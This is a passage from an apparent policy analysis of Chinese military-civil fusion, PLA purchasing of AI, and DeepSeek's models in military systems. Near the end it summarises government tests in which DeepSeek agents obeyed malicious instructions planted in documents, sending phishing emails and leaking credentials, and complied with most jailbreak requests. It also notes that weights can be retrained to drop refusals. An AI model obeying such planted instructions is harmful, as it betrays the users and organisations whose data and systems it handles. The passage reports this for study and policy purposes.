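Weighting the four channels equally is a choice, and someone who thinks shared technology matters far more than shared money would weight them differently. But the ratio of nearly three between the two countries' totals limits how much different weights could change the result. If each channel gets one whole-number score, the totals must be 4 for China and 11 for the United States, or 5 and 14. With a total of 4, China scores 1 on every channel and can't lead on any. With a total of 5, it has a single 2, and the United States has no score below 2. No set of weights could put China ahead in either case. Fractional scores would allow China to lead on one channel, but by less than a point.

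The benchmark supports the claim that the United States is well ahead, but not that it is "nearly three times" as integrated, or any other multiple. A score of 4 doesn't mean four times as much integration as a score of 1. If the same levels were numbered from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the totals of 5 and 14 would become 1 and 10, and the gap would be tenfold.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. Some of the Chinese figures date from 2007 to 2013, before Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, so they can't show whether the strategy worked and probably understate how integrated China is now. The data may understate American integration too, because American ties have grown. For the ranking to flip, though, China would have had to rise from near the bottom of the scale to near the top while the United States stood still. That is hard to believe given the continuing complaints about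 Chinese procurement.

China has also moved from military-civil fusion to a much broader approach called "national strategic integration", according to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025). The new approach is meant to join the most strategic parts of the economy, technology, the military and national security. A Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, has tightened control over research. A benchmark built from supplier counts and fund sizes could miss an effort at that level. However, *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025), also from IGCC, finds the new approach opaque and still in its infancy. The policy change is a reason to measure again in a few years, but it isn't yet evidence that China has caught up.

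An economy-wide average can also hide an industry in which the order is reversed. In shipbuilding, for example, China is more integrated than the United States. Its state shipbuilder makes merchant ships and warships, in some cases at the same yard, and the country's huge commercial orders keep its shipyards and welders busy between naval orders. American naval yards have little commercial work.

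Finally, the benchmark measures integration in peacetime. Governments can take over civilian resources in a war, and a country can prepare for that without buying much from private companies beforehand. The PLA has practiced moving troops and vehicles on civilian ferries, which would barely show up in contract or patent data. Cheung argues that Beijing has been preparing for a long militarized competition with the United States, and expects China's militarization to speed up. If so, the peacetime scores may be a poor guide to how much of its civilian economy China could use in a crisis. They may also be a poor guide for the United States, whose factories switched quickly to war production in the 1940s.

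### Can a state compel its way to integration?

A critic could accept all of these figures and still argue that they miss how much power each government has over companies. An American company can refuse its government, sue it or complain to a newspaper, but a Chinese company that gets a serious demand from the party-state can do little except delay. On this view, the Chinese military doesn't need to buy from a company regularly, because it can take what it wants at any time. The two systems would then differ in kind, and it would make little sense to score them on one scale by how often their militaries buy from companies.

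Ding replies that compulsion destroys the trust that integration needs. Economists call a version of this the hold-up problem, in which people invest less in something when a stronger partner can seize the results afterwards. A company that fears losing its designs has good reasons to keep its best engineers off anything with a military use. It may never apply for a license, and if it does work with the army, it has reason to be vague about what its product can do. These problems matter much more for a radar or an autopilot than for a warehouse, because radars and autopilots take years of joint work in which each side has to tell the other what isn't working.

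The low rate of defense work among private high-tech firms, about 2 percent in 2019, fits Ding's reply, as does Beijing's reliance on incentives. But both facts have other explanations, including slow payment and the conglomerates' hold on the big contracts. There is also evidence against a strong version of the reply. The new suppliers that McFaul and colleagues found among winners of Chinese military AI contracts appeared just a few years after Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies in 2020 and 2021. Their managers had recent reasons to distrust the state but sold to its military anyway. Fear of the state evidently doesn't always keep companies from military work, at least when they have little to lose abroad.

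The strength of the reply also depends on what the state wants to take. A frontier AI model is a very large file. An official could demand a copy, and the army could run it without the developer's cooperation if it had enough chips and competent engineers. This makes a model easier to seize than a jet engine, whose makers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. But the copy would start to go out of date immediately. The army would need the developer again for the next version, for help adapting the model to military data, and for an honest account of its weaknesses. Compulsion is a poor way to get these things, which include most of what a military user would need to know about safety.

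Both governments have legal powers to compel companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president make companies put government orders ahead of others, and China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 provides for requisitioning civilian property. The two countries differ greatly in what happens when a company objects, though the difference is one of degree. Because it concerns state leverage, it is no reason to raise China's integration score. The score therefore doesn't measure how free a Chinese developer is to refuse a military request. A lack of recorded enforcement wouldn't show that developers are free to refuse, because a government whose threats always work never has to carry them out.

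### Whether AI follows the average

None of the main indicators is specific to AI, and several fit it badly. Much of what makes an AI model good never appears in a patent, because developers keep it in code, training data and trade secrets. A supplier license matters more for a company that makes missile parts than for one whose software the army can download. America's high scores reflect decades of aerospace and electronics work, but the Pentagon signed its first large contracts for frontier models only in mid-2025.

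*Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and concentrates on technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. Universities played a much greater part in these fields than state-owned enterprises or government facilities did, and giants such as Huawei did not dominate. The paper does not measure whether the PLA uses these inventions. But if universities are that important, a comparison that relies on company licenses and procurement contests will miss some of the routes by which civilian research could reach the PLA. These routes may be well used, since several of China's leading engineering universities have worked for the defense industry for decades.

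This cuts against Ding's result somewhat, though I would not expect it to reverse the ranking for the economy as a whole.

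## Who supplies AI to the Chinese military

The best public evidence on AI in particular comes from the purchasing notices that the PLA posts online to reach bidders. The notices identify the organizations that sold AI to the armed forces and describe what the buyers wanted. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have published two studies of them. In the September 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years.

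Both teams used much the same method to pick AI projects out of a much larger volume of military purchasing. For the award notices, the researchers first searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then classified each result twice, once by checking the project title against a longer keyword list and once with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model that compared the notice with a written definition. They accepted the classification if both methods agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. The model also extracted the winner, the price and the competing bids, and the researchers checked a subset of its work by hand.

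This method defines AI notices broadly. The definition covers any notice that "may involve" AI, hardware that could run it, or the collection and processing of data, and the title keywords include "server", "simulation" and "data". Since servers can run AI, a routine server purchase could match the keywords and be classified as AI-related by the model without anyone checking it. Many of the 2,857 notices are probably for related hardware and data work rather than AI itself, and given their size, few are likely to involve frontier AI.

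### Many small firms and a few large state ones

3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent organization if the subsidiary's website named one, then looked up the ownership of the 338 organizations that had won two or more contracts. They call a company a nontraditional vendor if it reports no state ownership.

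| Category | Organizations | Disclosed contract value | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

The shares and the number of state-owned enterprises are calculated from the published figures. About a fifth of the companies' contracts and more than a third of the research institutions' contracts have no published price, so the money columns are approximate.

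Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations. They won 764 contracts, a little under half of the group's total and more than either other category, but received only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with long-standing defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, for work such as speech processing, translation and decision support.

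The PLA now buys AI from new firms as well as its older suppliers. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is the clearest case of a new firm doing more than supporting work. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues consider this one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete weapon system.

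A vendor labeled "nontraditional" is not necessarily independent. Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. iFlytek Digital belonged to the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues rely on what companies disclose and accept that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties. In *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, Liao and Arostegui (2026) argue that many supposedly private firms in sensitive sectors are subsidiaries of state conglomerates. Their example is a tendering company that marketed itself as a civilian contractor but belonged to China Electronics Technology Group, and was implicated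 in a major leak of classified information in 2024. The share of vendors that are independent of the state is therefore probably below three-quarters, perhaps well below.

University contracts are better evidence that military work has spread beyond the usual institutions. The Seven Sons of National Defense, universities that have served the arms industry for decades, won 114 contracts. But 51 universities won at least two, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks Chinese universities' defense links, rated 14 of them as medium or low risk and did not list another eight. Their contracts included navigation software for unmanned vehicles and a prototype for steering swarms.

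It is harder to tell whether the newcomers compete on equal terms. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they are listed as bidding on, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the common view that state firms face little competition. But the notices list at most three bidders each, and the comparison includes only organizations that had won at least twice, which raises all the rates. It also excludes the major weapons contracts, which the PLA has usually given to a state conglomerate without competition.

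The number of PLA notices for AI purchases rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report a 16 percent increase, but their figures give 20 percent. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues could not compare full years because notices from early 2023 are missing.

The 2,090 notices with a price average about $256,000 each and total $535.5 million, a small sum next to China's yearly military spending of several hundred billion dollars. By comparison, the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million on its four frontier AI awards of July 2025. The dataset contains no classified contracts, so these figures don't show that the PLA spends little on AI. Winning a public contract can lead to invitation-only work, which may be why thousands of organizations bid for such small jobs.

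### What the PLA asks for

The PLA's requests for proposals show what it wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and found projects in all of these areas, but no requests for a major weapon system. The PLA asked for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, recognize submarines in sonar recordings, and identify what a satellite is for. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and images, built from material in at least ten languages. Some requests named models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

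Many of the requests allow only three to six months between signing and completion. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as prototyping, in which the PLA buys many cheap experiments and expects some to fail. The small budgets fit that interpretation. The short deadlines contrast with the two- and three-year development cycles that, according to Liao and Arostegui, the Chinese military normally sets.

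The effect on safety depends on what happens to a prototype after it is built. Six months is enough to build and check a translation tool, and a system that never leaves the laboratory doesn't need operational testing. But if a unit puts a prototype straight into service, six months leaves little time for that testing. Probasco and colleagues could not find out which projects the PLA adopted. There is also no earlier set of requests for comparison, so it is unclear whether deadlines have become shorter, and they are not evidence that closer ties with companies have cut testing time.

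Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years. This may keep out firms set up to win a single contract, but it doesn't assess bidders' products. It also excludes young AI companies, which may have the newest methods.

### Signs of testing in the documents

Neither study set out to examine safety, so their evidence on it is incidental. Some PLA requests contain performance figures. The PLA asked for surveillance cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, up to 97 percent accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees from the camera, and the ability to track at least 350 vehicles at once. A request for deepfake detection software included three benchmark datasets for testing it.

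A buyer can use such figures to reject a product, but only if somebody checks them properly. To be 95 percent confident that a camera errs less than once in 10 million captures, a tester would need about 30 million captures without an error. The 97 percent figure depends on whose faces are in the test and how well lit they are, so a vendor choosing its own photographs could meet it with a system that fails at a real gate at night.

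A few awards paid for testing tools. Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract for an "uncertainty analysis module" and a verification environment for deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the purpose was probably to assess how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones, which could help find out when a drone's targeting fails. A subsidiary of a state aerospace conglomerate was to develop measures for verifying the performance of a drone's sensors. In the two university cases, integration appears to have given the PLA testing expertise from outside its own laboratories. These are a few of 2,857 contracts, and McFaul and colleagues do not count how many others concerned testing.

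There is less information on human control. The researchers' search terms included "human in the loop" (a person must approve an action), "explainability" and "traceability", but the choice of terms doesn't show how often the PLA asked for these features. Decision-support software leaves the choice to an officer in principle, but Probasco and colleagues expect the PLA to find it especially attractive because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment. Officers may find it hard to overrule software that their superiors trust more than them.

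Neither study describes a request that required a supplier to report failures after delivery, warn other users or submit to independent testing. This is only weak evidence that suppliers have no such duties, because the PLA could set them in contracts, classified annexes or general regulations, none of which would appear in a short public notice. Liao and Arostegui find that the Chinese military publishes almost nothing about how suppliers carry out their contracts. Other researchers also cannot easily search the requests for safety clauses, since the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive.

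The notices do share a surprising amount about what the PLA wants to buy. The PLA was open about wanting tools for deception and for tracking satellites, probably because it hoped to attract companies that had never worked for it. But the notices give rivals and the public no account of what worked or went wrong.

### What Chinese military writers say about unreliable AI

Specialists in China have written much more about testing than appears in the purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and war from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers and researchers wrote 16. They worried that nobody could explain or predict what some systems would do, that slightly altered inputs could fool them, and that unreliable weapons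 could kill civilians, hit friendly troops or start a war by mistake.

Their complaints about testing were more practical. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and tests are expensive and can be dangerous. The military also lacked common testing standards, so it was hard to compare results or to say how "intelligent" a system was. Some writers pointed out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades and that its exercises are milder than combat. A system trained on data from these exercises may also pass tests based on that data and then fail in battle.

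The writers also proposed remedies, including standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, and staged testing, in which engineers would check a drone alone and then as part of a swarm. Work on such methods has continued. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, attribute the difficulty of testing partly to emergence, meaning behavior that appears only when the parts of a system interact. *Reflections on the Test Evaluation of Military Intelligent Equipment* proposes combining specification tests with assessments of the equipment's capabilities and condition, and building a common platform for measuring its intelligence. These proposals suggest that specialists still found existing methods inadequate.

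China has general rules for testing weapons, including new regulations on the testing and appraisal of military equipment that Xi signed in February 2022, according to Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*. A researcher at a Beijing military think tank told the journalist Minnie Chan that the regulations were mainly meant to let the PLA, as the user of the weapons, make the final decision. This should make testers more independent of the manufacturer, though not necessarily of the military office that chose the product and would be embarrassed if it failed.

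A more recent survey suggests that the worries have shifted with the technology. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, reviewed more than 100 articles from early 2024 to mid-2025. Chinese authors wrote about hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. They also warned that officers could end up in "information cocoons", where they stop looking beyond what the software shows them, and that AI could make mistakes so unlike human ones that users would miss them. Researchers at a PLA institute had developed a framework for rating how vulnerable the army's AI systems are.

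In the RAND review, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. They cannot tell whether PLA researchers are uninterested in these dangers, discuss them only in classified journals or leave them to civilian specialists. Most of the writers Bresnick cites, by contrast, thought that military AI could make war between major powers more likely. This difference does not show that interest in escalation has faded, because it could come entirely from how the two studies selected articles. Bresnick searched for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", while many of the journals in the RAND review are about engineering.

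These writings are useful evidence because the writers were addressing other Chinese specialists and had little reason to reassure foreigners. However, they may know nothing about classified programs, and censorship discourages open criticism of the PLA. Bresnick assumed that writers who recommended improving something thought it deficient, which is reasonable but involves some guesswork. Despite their worries, the writers in Bresnick's sample generally favored building the systems, since they saw AI as China's best chance of catching up with the American military.

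### Fraud and weak inspection

Some of the people who judge bids and inspect products for the PLA have been corrupt or poorly trained. In 2016 Beijing abolished the General Armaments Department, the notoriously corrupt body that handled weapons research and buying, and divided its work among new offices. It also put tenders online to attract more bidders. Corruption continued in the new offices. In July 2023 the main equipment department announced an investigation into officials who leaked project information or helped particular companies win bids, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*. Li Shangfu, who ran the department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defense minister later that year.

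The journalist Alcott Wei reports that the Rocket Force banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid-evaluation experts within a few days, after an investigation covering nine years of purchasing. Exact technical requirements do not protect a purchase if the expert comparing the bids is working for one of the bidders.

Falsified bids affect testing more directly, because a company that falsified its bid documents may also have falsified the test results in them. Global Law Office (2026), a Chinese law firm, analyzed penalties in military purchasing and found that 35.7 percent were for bid rigging or collusion and 8.9 percent for fraudulent bids or false documents. It counted 35 penalties in 2025, more than three times the total for the previous three years, and another 18 in the first quarter of 2026. The Rocket Force's bans alone exceed this count, so it must be incomplete or treat a group of suppliers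 as one case. The rise could reflect stricter enforcement rather than more fraud.

AI suppliers are among those banned for bidding misconduct. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person IT firm, received a one-year ban in February 2026 for falsifying bid materials. Established institutions have also been banned, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025). It reports, based on notices seen by NTD's sister outlet The Epoch Times, that a PLA command banned three of the Seven Sons over alleged bid-rigging. Both outlets are strongly hostile to the Chinese government, so the claim needs better confirmation. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that the PLA has suspended or barred more than a dozen of China's leading cybersecurity companies since 2024. The PLA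 might otherwise have hired such companies to look for hidden flaws in its AI systems.

Nearly all of these penalties are for misconduct in bidding. The enforcement actions against cybersecurity companies, at least 21 since 2021, concerned bids rather than faulty products, and only 3.6 percent of the penalties in the law firm's analysis were for failing to perform a contract. A supplier might reasonably conclude from this public record that the PLA checks paperwork more strictly than performance, though the PLA may deal with technical failures through the private warning list it keeps for early concerns.

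State-owned enterprises pose a different problem. The heads of the ten big conglomerates hold the rank of vice minister, which can make them hard for a purchasing officer to challenge. Liao and Arostegui find that the resulting contracts often have vague specifications, weak performance benchmarks and flexible delivery dates. Without clear requirements, equipment can hardly fail a test. Small public requests that specify an error rate are an improvement, and buying from more commercial firms might make numerical requirements more common. However, the two kinds of contract differ greatly in size and difficulty, since requirements for a camera are much easier to specify than those for a fighter engine.

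Spreading contracts among hundreds of small companies also strains the PLA's inspectors. The PLA assigns military representatives to suppliers to oversee development and production, but their offices have too few staff and too little technical expertise. By 2022, civilians made up about 80 percent of the representatives. Liao and Arostegui consider the weaknesses most severe at private firms, which know less about military rules than the conglomerates do. Private firms may therefore get clearer requirements at the start of a contract but weaker supervision during it. It is unknown which effect is larger, because there are no public data comparing failure rates at private firms and conglomerates.

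*Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, from the Indian research center the Takshashila Institution, cites a PLA deputy brigade commander's warning that lowering test standards so that equipment passes could lead to defeat and get soldiers killed. The institution reads this as an acknowledgement that the PLA has probably fielded substandard equipment before. That is plausible, but the warning doesn't establish how common the practice is.

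Corruption could increase the demand for military AI. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) raises the possibility that, if corruption among senior officers persists, Chinese leaders will use AI in command to bypass commanders whose loyalty they doubt. They would then be relying on software from a purchasing system they have reason to distrust. Chinese specialists also already consider AI unreliable for command and think it lacks trustworthy data for the task.

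## DeepSeek's models in Chinese military systems

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, became famous outside China in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American systems of the time. By March, a PLA unit had named the company's models in a purchasing notice. American officials and journalists have since made several claims about DeepSeek and the PLA, some much better supported than others. Good public evidence shows that the PLA buys and uses the models. The US government asserts that DeepSeek also helps the PLA do so, but has published no proof. Nobody has published evidence that Beijing forced the company to help, although the common American account of military-civil fusion would predict such coercion.

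### What the PLA wants the models for

Counts of the purchasing notices differ because people have counted different things. According to TVB News' *US official* (2025), DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records by June 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens of separate documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters journalists saw a dozen such tenders, according to their investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* credits the Jamestown analysis with hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but this looks like a misreading, because Sunny Cheung reviewed several hundred PLA tenders in all and dozens of them named DeepSeek.

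*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes the Chinese military's requests in the most detail. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range (a practice network for attacking and defending computers) that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for software to control a group of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

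These jobs carry very different risks. An analyst can check a doubtful translation against the original, but an officer directing dozens of drones has little time to check a model's output.

In May 2025, a senior engineer at the Shenyang institute that designs fighter aircraft said that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, reports that a Chinese contractor says it has supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing open sources. The claim comes from the seller, but it is modest and plausible.

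The published demonstrations deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to assess a battle, so the comparison must rest on a very shallow idea of assessment. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometers an hour and reportedly runs on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model was only weeks old, so Norinco either used an earlier model or gave R1 a minor role.

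Beihang University has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose targets among small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The patent describes a method that the inventors may never put into practice. Reuters could not establish that all the products in the documents existed. There is therefore strong evidence of purchases, research and office work involving DeepSeek, but only weak evidence of its use in combat.

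### Contractors and chips

DeepSeek is not among the contract winners named in these accounts. The PLA hires integrators, companies that adapt a finished model and install it on the customer's machines. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts, a larger share than nontraditional vendors won in the wider AI purchasing data.

Shanxi 100 Trust, a small IT firm, won one of the biggest of these contracts before the PLA banned it in February 2026 over falsified bid materials. It is cleared for classified work and builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Its known defense contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (ten million is about $1.4 million), are all for AI hardware. A company that mainly sells servers may not be equipped to detect when a language model chooses targets badly.

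Charles Sun, who wrote the Diplomat article, gives two reasons why such firms succeed. When the model is free, bidders compete on how fast they can adapt and install it, which favors small companies. American export controls have also made Nvidia chips hard to get, so integrators depend on Huawei hardware and on the state's goodwill, which they can earn through military work. Both reasons are plausible, but 100 Trust is the only firm he examines closely, and he does not compare the winners with firms that lost.

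The Cyberspace Force's purchasing department issued the ban, which applies across every branch of the military and also covers the firm's legal representative and bidding agent. Sun suspects 100 Trust overstated what it could do. The penalty concerned bid documents, so it does not show that the systems were faulty. But the PLA had relied on 100 Trust to install another company's models, and it is unclear who now maintains the systems the firm had already delivered.

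The evidence on which chips the PLA uses is mixed. Reuters found 35 patent applications over two years in which academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons cited Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA had turned in 2025 to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, which Reuters could not confirm. Both could be true, since patents often describe research done on older machines. The choice of chip matters for testing because engineers often compress or convert a model to fit a different chip, which can change its answers. A good result on Nvidia chips in a university laboratory may not hold on a Huawei server in a headquarters.

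### Whether DeepSeek helps, and whether it has a choice

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. According to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*, the official said that this went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models. The distinction matters because anyone can download the public models without DeepSeek's help. The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had also provided technology services to PLA research institutions, which would count as extra help, but the published accounts give no details or proof. The official also accused DeepSeek of using shell companies to get restricted chips but declined to say whether it had succeeded, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The State Department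 repeated the accusation of military support in October.

The US government may know more than it can publish, but the other evidence that American politicians cite is not directly about whether DeepSeek works for the PLA. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* alleges that Americans' data passes from DeepSeek through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated as a Chinese military company. That is a risk to DeepSeek's users, but it does not prove that DeepSeek works for the PLA. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports on a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, about Nvidia's technical assistance to DeepSeek. The letter describes the military use as coming after that assistance.

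A contract naming DeepSeek, a version made for the military, or meetings between its engineers and officers would be better evidence of direct cooperation. The closest public example involves a different developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what was discussed.

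Neither DeepSeek nor China's defense ministry answered Reuters' questions about military uses. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, partly because Chinese authorities might gain access to American data. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who responded by accusing Washington of stretching the concept of national security and promising to protect Chinese companies. Mao's reply does not address the PLA's use of the models.

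No public evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek was compelled to help the PLA, and the State Department says the company acted "willingly". Beijing does pressure DeepSeek in other matters. McFaul and Bresnick note official guidance meant to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek has committed to running its models on more domestic hardware. Chinese law also gives the state ways to demand cooperation, and a demand that stayed secret would leave no public record. But the PLA has little reason to coerce DeepSeek for models it can download. It would need the company's cooperation only for things the company has not published, such as training data, unreleased models or its engineers' time.

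### What open weights change

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls receives its customers' requests there, so it can look for prohibited uses, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once and shut the model down. This control allowed Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded. In May 2026 the PLA invited comments on a project that required models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. DeepSeek could not see what officers typed into such a system.

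DeepSeek learns of a failure in a PLA system only if the PLA reports it. If DeepSeek discovered a dangerous fault, it could publish a corrected version, but the old one would stay in service until a contractor replaced it. DeepSeek also cannot refuse to let the PLA use its models. Its managers' disapproval would change nothing, so we cannot infer from the company's silence whether they approve of the PLA's plans.

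The license for the first release of DeepSeek's V3 model, in December 2024, prohibited any military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT license, an open-source license that allows use for any purpose, and it released an updated V3 under the same license in March 2025. I know of no attempt to enforce the earlier ban, and it is hard to imagine how DeepSeek could have detected a violation on a closed military network.

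Meta had the same problem with its open-weight Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that the PLA had no authorization, but it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded. That same month Meta allowed US defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT alongside Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI developed for US forces. Both had reached the demonstration stage. Meta had consented only to Defense Llama, but that did not stop the Chinese researchers from building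 ChatBIT.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The laboratory's DeepSeek model was probably built on an American one, because DeepSeek made its model of that size by retraining Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model.

So a company loses control over how its model is used because of the way it releases the model, and this would also happen in a country with no policy of military-civil fusion. A Chinese company that kept its best model on its own servers could at least notice military use, though whether it could refuse would depend on how much leverage the state had over it.

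Keeping a model closed does not completely prevent military use. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained their own models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. The American developers have no control over the resulting systems, but they can still look for suspicious accounts and block certain answers, which Meta and DeepSeek cannot do.

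An open-weight developer can still delay a model, publish a weaker one or leave dangerous material out of the training data. The state can also intervene before release. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models. Such a rule could keep the models from foreigners, but it would not keep them from the PLA.

### What testers have found

Because the developer is not involved, the integrator or the military unit has to do the testing. Chinese military researchers have done some of this testing, and Cheung and Lau summarize several of their papers. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that V3 sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Evaluators at defense research institutes found that response times fluctuate and that results are hard to reproduce when the network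 is under stress. They also found that the tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions.

Some of this work looks weak in other ways. The academy's researchers reportedly preferred V3 for small autonomous platforms because it is more compact than R1. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Another paper puts DeepSeek at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. One group recommends distributed verification, watermarks and multifactor login, which would protect a model against theft and tampering but would not stop it from choosing the wrong target.

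The best published measurements come from the US government. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) against leading American ones in 2025. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, and two of the security results matter most here:

| Test | Result for R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model | American models |
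|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: testers plant malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task | Agents were 12 times as likely to obey | Baseline |
| Jailbreaking: testers make openly malicious requests using a common trick to get around refusals | Complied with 94% | Complied with 8% |

Hijacking should worry a military user most, because intelligence work largely involves reading material that an enemy may have written. An opponent could hide instructions in a document or web page that a DeepSeek agent later processes. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. An isolated network would make it harder to send stolen data out, but a hijacked agent could still leave a ship out of a report. The ratio of 12 does not measure how often attacks succeed, and a PLA contractor may have added filters that the public version lacks.

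A model's vulnerability to jailbreaking matters less to the PLA because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A unit that wants "intelligent attack" would also regard refusals as a defect. The same vulnerability is a danger to anyone else who might be a target.

CAISI is part of a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, so its test results call for some caution. But anyone can download these models and repeat the tests. Open weights help information sharing because American testers can examine the same base model that PLA units install, though not the PLA's modified versions.

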